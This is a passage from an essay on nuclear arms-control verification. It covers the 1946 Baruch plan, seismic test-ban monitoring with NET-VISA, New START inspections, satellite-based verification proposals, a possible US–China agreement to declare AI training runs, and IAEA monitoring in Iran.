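The American plan would have taken effect in stages. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium and thorium, including deposits in the Soviet Union, then take over the production plants, and finally the work on explosives. Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once a control system was working and the punishments were in place. Acheson's committee had written that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop production when the Authority opened. The consultants added that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still have nuclear plants on its soil and be in "a favorable position".

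The United States would also have taken some risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets the country had to reveal during the talks could shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

Wallace thought the proposed order of steps was unfair. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its nuclear research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned what it wanted in the early stages and then abandoned the plan with little loss.

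Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June, in a draft that the United Nations circulated as the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). States would first renounce atomic weapons. They would destroy all existing bombs within three months of the agreement and pass laws to punish violators. A committee would meanwhile study how to make sure everyone complied. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

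Gromyko later denied that his plan left punishment entirely to national governments. In late July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that inspection could never guarantee peace.

The Soviet position softened that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from Stalin's archive in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, reported that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for leaving out international control. Molotov suggested permanent control with "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. In 1947 the Soviet Union also offered to let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer,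 who wrote a history of the negotiations, thought the Americans should have explored this offer, which would have moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of inspectors' powers.

At the end of December 1946, 10 of the Commission's 12 members approved a report based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the Commission. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

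### A commitment problem in two directions

Each government could see how the other's proposed order of steps might be used against it. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would first reveal its mines and laboratories and then have to trust the United States to give up its bombs. Several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and a survey of these sites would have shown them where to strike. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would first destroy its bombs and then have to trust Stalin not to build any. In August 1945, he had ordered a crash programme to build one.

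Suppose, with invented figures, that a completed deal is worth 10 to each side and having no deal is worth 0. If the Soviet Union reveals its sites and the United States then keeps its bombs, the Soviet Union loses 5. Let *q* be the chance that the other side will complete the deal. The Soviet Union gains on average by going first only if

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > 0

which means that *q* must be more than one third. If the United States would lose 20 by disarming while the Soviet Union secretly armed, the same calculation requires *q* to be more than two thirds. Neither side will go first if it puts the other's chance of keeping its word below the figure it needs.

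Better inspection could have helped reassure the Americans, because it would have made a secret Soviet programme easier to detect. It would have done much less to reassure the Soviet Union, because the United States could have kept its bombs openly by declaring that the controls were not yet good enough.

Rivals who distrust each other can sometimes trade in small steps, so that neither risks much at once. The 1946 plan was hard to divide into such steps. Once American officials knew where the Soviet sites were, the Soviet Union could not take that information back. The United States still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and even the last few could have destroyed cities.

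### Could another offer have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson–Lilienthal report was a sincere proposal. Baruch's sincerity is harder to judge. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who holds that Baruch designed his version as an "obvious propaganda ploy". But Baruch also privately pressed Byrnes to seek the abolition of all weapons, which suggests that he believed in his proposal. By mid-1946, however, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the American government had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating only for propaganda purposes. Officials could therefore be content with a Soviet refusal even if the plan had not been designed to provoke one.

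Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Their evidence is strong. American officials were rapidly demobilising their troops and wanted the bomb to protect Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin was hostile to foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was "certain" Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

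Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, and a government can build a weapon that it would be willing to trade away. Historians also know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Still, a compromise on the veto alone would probably not have been enough. When Zaidi and Dafoe imagine how control might have succeeded, they change the politics rather than the plan, for example by having Stalin die in 1945 or making the two countries equally strong.

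### What better machines could have changed

Machines would have helped most with detection. Cameras and sensors could have done much of the dreary inspection work, which the consultants expected to take hundreds of people at a single plant. Better monitoring from a distance might also have corrected American estimates of Soviet progress. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to build a bomb soon, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American analysts.

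But the Commission's technical experts did not think detection was insoluble, even with the equipment of 1946. Their committee reported that October that it had found no scientific reason to suppose effective control was technologically impossible. It deliberately did not consider whether control was politically feasible. The Soviet member called the conclusions "hypothetical and conditional" because they rested on limited information, most of it American.

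A monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, as Coe and Vaynman suggest, might also have made inspection less threatening. But Skobel'tsyn, who distrusted an American authority, could have distrusted American equipment too. The location of a mine would also be harder to conceal than the details of what went on inside a plant.

The order of disarmament would have remained a problem. The Commission wanted the power to decide when each stage was complete, and reliable instruments could have reduced disputes over those decisions, but they could not have made the United States hand over its last bombs.

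Automatic penalties would have removed the need for a vote after each violation, but governments would first have had to agree on the rules that triggered them. The Soviet Union had already refused to let a majority punish it without its consent, and had no obvious reason to let a machine do so. Someone would also have had to supply the troops and aircraft. Even if a neutral AI had commanded them, both governments would have had to agree on who built it and who could overrule it.

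In 1957, governments settled for creating the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had much weaker powers than the Authority would have had. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay on lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement of this kind may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology.

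## Monitoring US and Russian nuclear tests and missiles from afar

After the plan for an international atomic authority failed, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated narrower limits, first on nuclear tests and then on missiles. Each could detect the other's explosions with seismometers and photograph its missile bases from satellites. As these instruments improved, the two governments could accept limits that they had once thought impossible to check. But limits on warheads still depended on inspectors, who have not visited an American or Russian missile base since the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted their work.

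### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted on-site inspections, visits by foreign or international inspectors to places where banned activity could occur. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, while the United States asked for seven.

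Daley, a Canadian professor who writes about AI and arms control, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. The chance of catching a secret test also depended on the instruments, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 suspicious tremors occur in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose at random which to visit. Seven inspections would have a 7% chance of finding the test, and three would have a 3% chance. If better seismometers cut the number of suspicious tremors to 10, three inspections would have a 30% chance. In the earlier example with heavy penalties, a 20% chance of being caught was enough to deter cheating, so better seismometers would have deterred it even with three inspections, while adding four inspections without them would not have been enough.

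That August, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty that avoided the dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but not underground tests, which all three countries continued until the early 1990s.

Doubts about detecting underground tests had a physical basis. A country can weaken the seismic waves from a bomb by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to describe how American politicians argued about it. Opponents of a full ban assumed that a cheat would find suitable rock, dig the cavity and contain every other sign of the explosion. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what a country would risk if it were caught. The science limited what either side could plausibly claim, but it did not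 settle how much risk to accept.

### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two governments agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. To check this limit, each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions as well as detect them. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the US Senate had still not approved the treaty during the Reagan administration, amid arguments over Soviet cheating.

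The trouble was partly geological, because the rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, transmitted seismic waves more efficiently than the rock under the American site in Nevada. A bomb of the same size therefore produced a stronger signal at distant stations when it was tested there. Analysts who relied on the Nevada scale would overestimate the size of Soviet explosions and could report violations that had not happened.

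In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. In these Joint Verification Experiments, the visitors ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Distant seismometers recorded the same explosions, and comparing their estimates with the on-site measurements made the remote instruments more useful. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules that kept a right to measure the largest tests on site, and the 1974 limit on test size finally took legal effect.

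### From a tremor to a suspected test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans nuclear test explosions everywhere. Advisers to its preparatory organisation stressed that the ban covers explosions of any size (CTBTO, 2019). Daley notes that an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty has 187 signatories (CTBTO, 2025) but is still not in force, because several countries whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The preparatory organisation runs the monitoring system provisionally.

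According to a CTBTO conference programme (2025), this International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that detect sound under water and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. The stations and 16 laboratories are spread across 89 countries.

A seismic station continuously sends its recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there compares the strength of the signal over a short, recent period with its average over a longer one. It counts a sudden rise as a detection, which may come from an earthquake, a bomb, a passing lorry or a distant storm.

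A program called Global Association then looks for detections at different stations that could have a common source. Seismic waves take a known time to cover a given distance, so waves from a real event should reach each station at a predictable moment. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues write in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* that the program produces a first list of events after one hour, a second after four and a third after six. The centre uses the earlier lists to request extra recordings from auxiliary stations.

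Human analysts then review the six-hour list. They correct arrival times, discard false events, separate events that the software merged, and search the recordings for events it missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which is ready about two days after the event. According to Graham and Le Bras in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, a seismic event needs signals from at least three of the network's primary stations to be included.

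Software then screens out events that are clearly natural, such as earthquakes too deep for anyone to have drilled to. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham expect this to remove about 32% of events. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, too small for the screening to consider, and 19% have too little data. The software examines the remaining 14% but cannot rule them out. Nearly all of these are ordinary earthquakes too, so failing to rule out an event does not mean accusing anyone of a nuclear test.

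The CTBTO gives governments data and analysis but leaves them to decide whether a country has broken the treaty.

### What NET-VISA finds and what it misses

The automatic lists contain many mistakes. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), a study on sorting real events from false ones, reports that analysts later rejected more than 58% of the software-created events in its data. One reason is that Global Association ignores stations that should have detected the supposed event but did not.

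NET-VISA, which began as a research project in 2009, uses this missing information. For each possible event, the program compares two explanations for a particular set of recorded signals: either the event caused them, or it did not happen and something else caused them. The program accounts for how often earthquakes occur in the area, how well the arrival times and directions fit, and how likely each station was to detect an event of that size. It estimates most of these probabilities from events that analysts have confirmed.

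Suppose three stations record signals that are each 20 times as likely if an event happened as if it did not (the figures here are invented). If the signals are independent, together they favour the event by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000 to 1. But four stations closer to the supposed source record nothing, and each had an 80% chance of detecting a real event. The chance that all four would miss it is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. Multiplying 8,000 by 0.0016 reduces the evidence to about 13 to 1, which is too weak to establish an event in a place where events are rare.

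Arora reported in *Global Seismic Monitoring* that NET-VISA missed about 50% fewer events than the system then in use. Later operation supported this. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the older program missed about 30% of the events in the final bulletin, and NET-VISA missed 14%. The share of false events hardly fell, as about 53% of the events NET-VISA listed had no match in the final bulletin, compared with 56% for the older program. This is partly because the developers gave a missed event ten times the weight of a false one when they tuned NET-VISA.

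The effect on the final bulletin was smaller, because analysts were already finding many of the missed events by hand. Since January 2018 they have used NET-VISA as a second check after working through the older program's list. Ali and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days and found that the analysts' list of events grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day, after the analysts began using NET-VISA. A comparison of different years can't rule out other causes. But a rise in earthquakes does not explain the increase, because there were fewer earthquakes in the same period, which made the older program's list slightly shorter.

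People still do much of the searching. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh found that about 17% of events in the final bulletin came from searches after the automatic list had missed them, some with NET-VISA's help. Most of these events were below magnitude 4. In 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing a version of NET-VISA that could run the full automatic process, as they reported in *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. The centre was still modifying NET-VISA in 2025, according to Shashkin's *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*.

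NET-VISA learns from past earthquakes, so its developers gave every location some chance of an event to keep the program from overlooking a bomb in a place that rarely has earthquakes. When they ran it on data from North Korea's 2013 test, the event scored 821.5, and its location reduced the score by only 12.7. That is reassuring for a large explosion that many stations recorded, but location matters more for a very small one because the evidence from the stations is weaker.

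NET-VISA works from a list of detections, so it cannot recover a signal that the earlier software missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a successor, SIGVISA, which could get more from the same stations because it analyses the recordings themselves. In the paper's tests, SIGVISA found many more small events at the same rate of false ones, and its average location error was four times smaller.

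### North Korea and the tremors of June 2020

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, the first in 2006 and the latest in 2017. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in a statement carried by Kazakhstan's national data centre in October 2025 that the CTBTO's monitoring network had detected all six (KNDC, 2025). The first, at magnitude 4.1, appeared on the network's automatic list although the network was far from complete. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. To establish that, the network relies on its air samplers. Fifty-five days after the 2013 test, a station in Japan picked up radioactive xenon.

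Detecting North Korea's nuclear tests did not stop them. The country never signed the test ban, and it went on testing for 11 years despite UN Security Council sanctions. Member states will be able to request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event only once the treaty is in force, according to Scoop's *CTBTO on the unusual seismic event detected in DRPK*.

A much smaller event was a harder test of the network. In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the explosion at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded the event from about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw traced it to China's test site at Lop Nur. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details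 on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" it was anything other than a single explosion. China denied the accusation, according to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

The CTBTO did not support the American account. Floyd first said that the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. In a second statement (CTBTO, 2026), he said that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from a Japanese research institute, places both events well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site. These distances count against a single explosion there, though location estimates for such weak events can be far off. Floyd said that the data alone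 could not establish the cause with confidence.

CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found no conclusive evidence for or against the accusation. The public evidence so far is too weak to show whether China tested a weapon.

Floyd also said that the network can currently identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, a more modest claim than his October 2025 statement that it "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". The treaty bans explosions of any size, so some banned tests are too small for the network to identify reliably, and decoupling would raise that threshold. North Korea's experience suggests that a country could not develop its first bombs entirely below the threshold without a serious risk of exposure, but a country with decades of test data might learn something useful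 from much smaller explosions.

Better software could narrow the gap, but lowering the threshold also brings in more earthquakes. There are typically about ten times as many earthquakes for each one-point drop in magnitude, so analysts who examined everything down to magnitude 2.75 would have several times as many events to check as they do at 3.5. No plausible increase in staff could keep up, which is a strong argument for more automation.

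The United States also set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its own ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reported that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test. Washington had meanwhile raised its suspicions about nuclear tests with Beijing in confidential talks, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quoted the *Wall Street Journal*.

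An inspection soon after the event might have revealed more than any of these methods, but it would have been a large operation. The CTBTO expected to ship about 150 tonnes of equipment for a practice inspection in Namibia in 2026, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*.

### Counting missiles from orbit

Missiles and bombers are easier to monitor than small explosions because satellites can photograph them. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, the two governments therefore limited launchers, such as silos and submarine launch tubes, and checked them mainly by national technical means, especially satellites. They promised not to interfere with each other's sensors, a rule that Gleason (2020) traces to the 1972 treaty on anti-missile defences. They also agreed not to hide what the sensors were meant to detect.

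The second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, never came into force because the US Senate did not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that both countries nevertheless observed its limits until 1986 without on-site inspections. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile brought up about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, so building dozens of silos is hard to hide. In 2021, researchers outside government found 320 new silos that China was building (Korda, 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*).

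The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, but satellites alone could not verify compliance. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from the outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons outside the casing, without learning much else about the warheads.

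Better machines do not always replace inspectors. With the neutron detector, inspectors could get a clear answer to a narrow question, but they had to carry it up to the missile, because too few neutrons from a warhead travel far enough for a satellite to measure them.

### What inspectors did under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their weapons, and they notified each other of changes in between. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check this information.

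Morić, a physicist at Princeton University, and Korda, of the Federation of American Scientists, describe how inspectors counted warheads. The inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host showed them its front section under a cover that hid the design. They counted the bumps in the cover and compared the total with the number the host had declared for that missile. If the host said an object under the cover was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

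The inspections had gaps. Once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to lock it down, and American inspectors saw Russian mobile launchers leave in that time. Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on an American submarine missile might conceal extra warheads. Neither side could enter the buildings where the other stored its spare warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, an assessment from a conservative American think tank, criticizes the treaty for dropping an earlier treaty's requirements for continuous monitoring of a Russian missile factory and displays of weapons for satellites.

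American officials still valued the inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, as saying that from an intelligence perspective "we're better off with it". Each side could count missiles in the open by satellite, but relied on the inspections and data exchanges to learn how many warheads those missiles carried.

Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the United States of seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine while trying to get into its nuclear facilities. Washington responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's main limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year, but the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.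 Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's growing arsenal. The formal ban on interfering with each other's satellites lapsed with the treaty, as the Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned.

The period after the inspections stopped gave some indication of what remote sensors can do alone. In January 2025 the State Department reported "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this finding as evidence that satellites could support a new agreement. It is good evidence that satellites could detect a large build-up of missiles, but much weaker evidence that they could detect a few dozen extra warheads on existing ones.

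### Showing weapons to satellites

Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement without on-site inspections. It would keep New START's limits, restore the exchange of data and add what they call "cooperative technical means". National technical means only require a country not to hide its weapons, but under this proposal it would also display them when the other side's satellites passed overhead. This has a precedent in earlier treaties. In the early 1990s, the United States cut up old bombers and left them in the open for Soviet, and later Russian, satellites to photograph.

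| What the agreement would check | What a country would show | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos and submarines | The inside of a silo or launch tube, with its door open | Whether the object inside is a real missile |
| Bombers | Aircraft in the open, with identifying codes | Which weapons they carry |
| Mobile launchers | Launchers at their base, with codes or simple markings | Where launchers on patrol are |
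| Warheads on a missile | The uncovered front section | Whether each object is a nuclear warhead |
| Warheads in storage | The roads and gates around the building | How many warheads are inside |

The inspecting side would choose a silo or submarine and set a short period for the other to open it. The check would depend heavily on image quality. In a commercial image with a resolution of 30 centimetres, Morić and Korda could see five bumps inside a submarine's open tubes, but could not tell whether they were missiles or seals to keep out water. Government satellites can take sharper images. A secret American one that President Donald Trump posted online in 2019 had a resolution of about 10 centimetres.

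Optical satellites cannot see through cloud, so the proposal also relies on radar. A radar satellite sends out microwaves and measures their reflections, which works at night and in bad weather. AI software would find, count and classify the aircraft in radar images of an air base. When the sky cleared, the system would direct an optical satellite to read the codes on particular bombers. People could then compare the codes with the declared locations.

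Software could also detect signs of activity that no satellite had captured directly. It can compare two radar images of the same place and find very small changes in the surface, such as the tracks of a lorry that passed after the first image was taken. Morić and Korda suggest covering the roads around a warhead store with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, so that vehicles would leave clearer traces. Concrete blocks in front of the gates would force anyone removing warheads to bring in heavy equipment, which would give satellites more time to detect the activity.

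Like the automatic stage of the test-ban network, this use of AI would sort through more data than people could and pass on what looked unusual. It would probably raise many false alarms too. As a hypothetical example, if satellites photographed 100 sites four times a day and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the images, it would produce 1,460 false alarms a year. If there were one real violation that year, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

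NET-VISA had more examples to learn from than this software would. Analysts in Vienna confirm tens of thousands of earthquakes and other events every year, but there are few known cases of a country secretly removing warheads from a store. Developers could instead train the software on ordinary traffic and have it flag anything different, but maintenance or a military exercise could also look different. Morić and Korda show that the software can find aircraft in real images, but they do not measure how often it would be wrong in a working agreement.

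### Decoys and disputed images

A cheating country could put an inflatable decoy in an empty silo or cover a real missile to make the silo look empty. Morić and Korda suggest painting missiles in distinctive colours, lighting the inside of silos and putting radar reflectors in empty ones. These measures would make honest displays clearer, but a cheat could paint a decoy or place a reflector over a missile. Surprise would protect better, because loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours and a satellite that returned more often than that would have a good chance of seeing the lorries and cranes.

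Warheads are harder to monitor because a satellite could count the objects on the front of a missile but could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy without a radiation measurement. The count would therefore give an upper limit on the number of warheads on that missile. That is enough to detect an excess, unless the country removes some warheads before the satellite passes and puts them back afterwards. The proposal tries to prevent this by giving the country little notice of which missile it must uncover.

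The two sides could instead simplify verification by agreeing to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, but the official total could then differ from the actual one. New START did this for bombers, counting one warhead for each regardless of what it could carry. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that carry 4 warheads each but could carry 10. If the rule counts 4 for each missile, the country could add 600 warheads without changing its official total. If the rule counts 10, its official total is 1,000 warheads when it has only 400, and it may refuse to sign.

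Stored warheads would remain the largest gap in monitoring. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons and the United States has about 200, none of which New START covered. Satellites might detect a large movement of these weapons out of storage, but Morić and Korda accept that satellites could miss a small one. They also suggest that inspectors might first visit sites where a country says it has no warheads, and satellites would then watch those sites for new construction. Even this largely remote system would therefore work better if people first gathered information on site, as the scientists did in 1988.

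When an image was ambiguous, the two governments would discuss it in a joint commission like the one New START had. Commercial images would help, because a government could show them to the other side and to the public without revealing what its own satellites can do. Morić and Korda also think that a refusal to explain an image would often be more telling than the image. This is reasonable, but the case of Iraq showed that refusal is not proof of guilt. The commission would also have no neutral judge, so if the two governments disagreed about what an image showed, each would draw its own conclusion and respond as it saw fit.

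Morić and Korda claim that satellites could eventually give nearly as much confidence as New START's inspections. That is plausible for launchers if both sides cooperate, but too optimistic for warheads, since better cameras would not show what is inside a closed building or a metal cone. Their stronger argument is that an agreement with these gaps would be better than no agreement. It would expose a build-up large enough to change the balance between two countries that already have thousands of warheads each.

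### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley uses this history to examine a possible agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size. Large runs are fairly easy to notice because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. The purpose would be to warn each side about the other's large runs, without limiting them.

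He draws three warnings from arms control. First, evidence of compliance often reveals secrets too, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described. Records that show the size of a training run could also show how fast a country can deploy its chips. Second, better analysis makes this problem worse, because software that detects a hidden run can also extract more secrets from harmless records, including old ones. Third, governments decide how much doubt is acceptable, and opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

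Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents in the other country then demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The nuclear record supports some of this. Putin's complaint about access to Russian facilities fits the first warning, although the war in Ukraine was clearly a larger reason for suspending New START. The argument over decoupling fits the third. But seismology does not fit the second well. Better seismometers made it possible to monitor smaller explosions without making governments much more afraid of spying, because they reveal little about a country's other military activities. Daley's cycle is most likely where the same data show both compliance and valuable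 secrets, as records of AI training would.

To slow the cycle, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate information about compliance from all other information, and that let the monitored country check what left its facilities. He also wants a trusted panel to test suspected ways of cheating before they become political arguments. The scientists who prepared the test ban did similar work over two decades, but he thinks AI is changing too fast for that and proposes short rounds of testing that governments could revise. Timing would matter as much as accuracy. Daley notes that if monitors discovered a banned training run only after somebody had copied the finished model, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

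## Automated monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme

Machines inside a nuclear plant can measure much more than satellites and distant seismometers, which need no permission from the country they monitor, but they stay only as long as the host allows. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began running such machines in Iran in 2016. In June 2022 Iran removed those it had accepted under a 2015 agreement. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and since then the agency has not known where Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium.

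### How much missing uranium matters

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. These countries also accept safeguards, under which the IAEA monitors civilian nuclear material through accounting, seals, cameras and inspections. Each country declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check that none is missing.

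Inspectors cannot account for every gram, so they look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The agency also has to notice the loss while governments still have time to respond, so it aims to detect it within about a month for highly enriched uranium and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can go into a weapon.

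About 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. To raise that share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while bomb designers want about 90%.

These percentages make the last steps look harder than they are. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and loses no uranium-235. It has to remove 809 heavier atoms to reach 3.67%, 988 to reach 60% and 992 to reach 90%. By the standard formula for centrifuge work, going from 60% to 90% takes about 1% of the work needed to make the same amount of 90% material from natural uranium. A plant that needed a year for the whole process could therefore go from 60% to 90% in less than a week, not counting the time to rearrange its pipes, so a monthly check could easily come too late.

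### Limits designed to give a year's warning

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits in the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time. The negotiators defined this more narrowly than usual, as the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, excluding the additional time needed to build the weapon.

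That time depends on how many centrifuges a country has, how much enriched uranium it has stored and how highly enriched it is. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges in July 2015, about 10,200 of them enriching, and would have needed two to three months. The association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* gives the new limits as 6,104 centrifuges, with 5,060 enriching.

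Iran also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for 15 years, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level. That much gas contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, of which 7.4 kilograms is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran would therefore have had to enrich a large amount of fresh uranium as well to make a bomb. American intelligence agencies estimated in January 2019 that the breakout time was about a year (Arms Control Association, 2021). If inspectors noticed a violation within a month, governments would have had about 11 months to decide on a response and carry it out.

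### What the machines measured

At the Natanz enrichment plant, the IAEA installed a device called the Online Enrichment Monitor. A detector on a pipe measures gamma rays from uranium-235 to determine how much of it is passing through. Pressure and temperature readings give the total amount of uranium gas, and a computer calculates the enrichment level from the two amounts. The agency had previously relied on samples, which could take three weeks or more to ship to Austria and analyse. It still took some samples after installing the monitor, because laboratory results are more precise.

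The host country has a reason to interfere with such a device. The agency therefore put the parts in sealed boxes, connected them with special tubing and covered them with a paint that shows tampering. The monitor can run on batteries and encrypts the data it sends. These precautions make it hard to falsify a measurement without the agency noticing, but they do not stop the host from removing the device.

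The deal also required Iran to accept electronic seals that report their condition to inspectors, according to the text published by the American non-profit NTI. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or moved a machine. Cameras recorded what happened around the equipment between visits. In a 2017 speech, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, cited about 2,000 seals in Iran and hundreds of thousands of camera images a day. These devices supplemented the work of IAEA inspectors, who spent about 3,000 days a year in the field in Iran, twice as many as in 2013.

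The monitoring extended beyond the enrichment plants. For 25 years the agency was to follow uranium from its production as ore concentrate to the plant that converted it, and for 20 years to track rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge. A secret enrichment plant would have needed both uranium and centrifuges, so hiding the building would not have been enough. The consultants who designed the 1946 atomic authority had also wanted to monitor the whole chain from mine to bomb.

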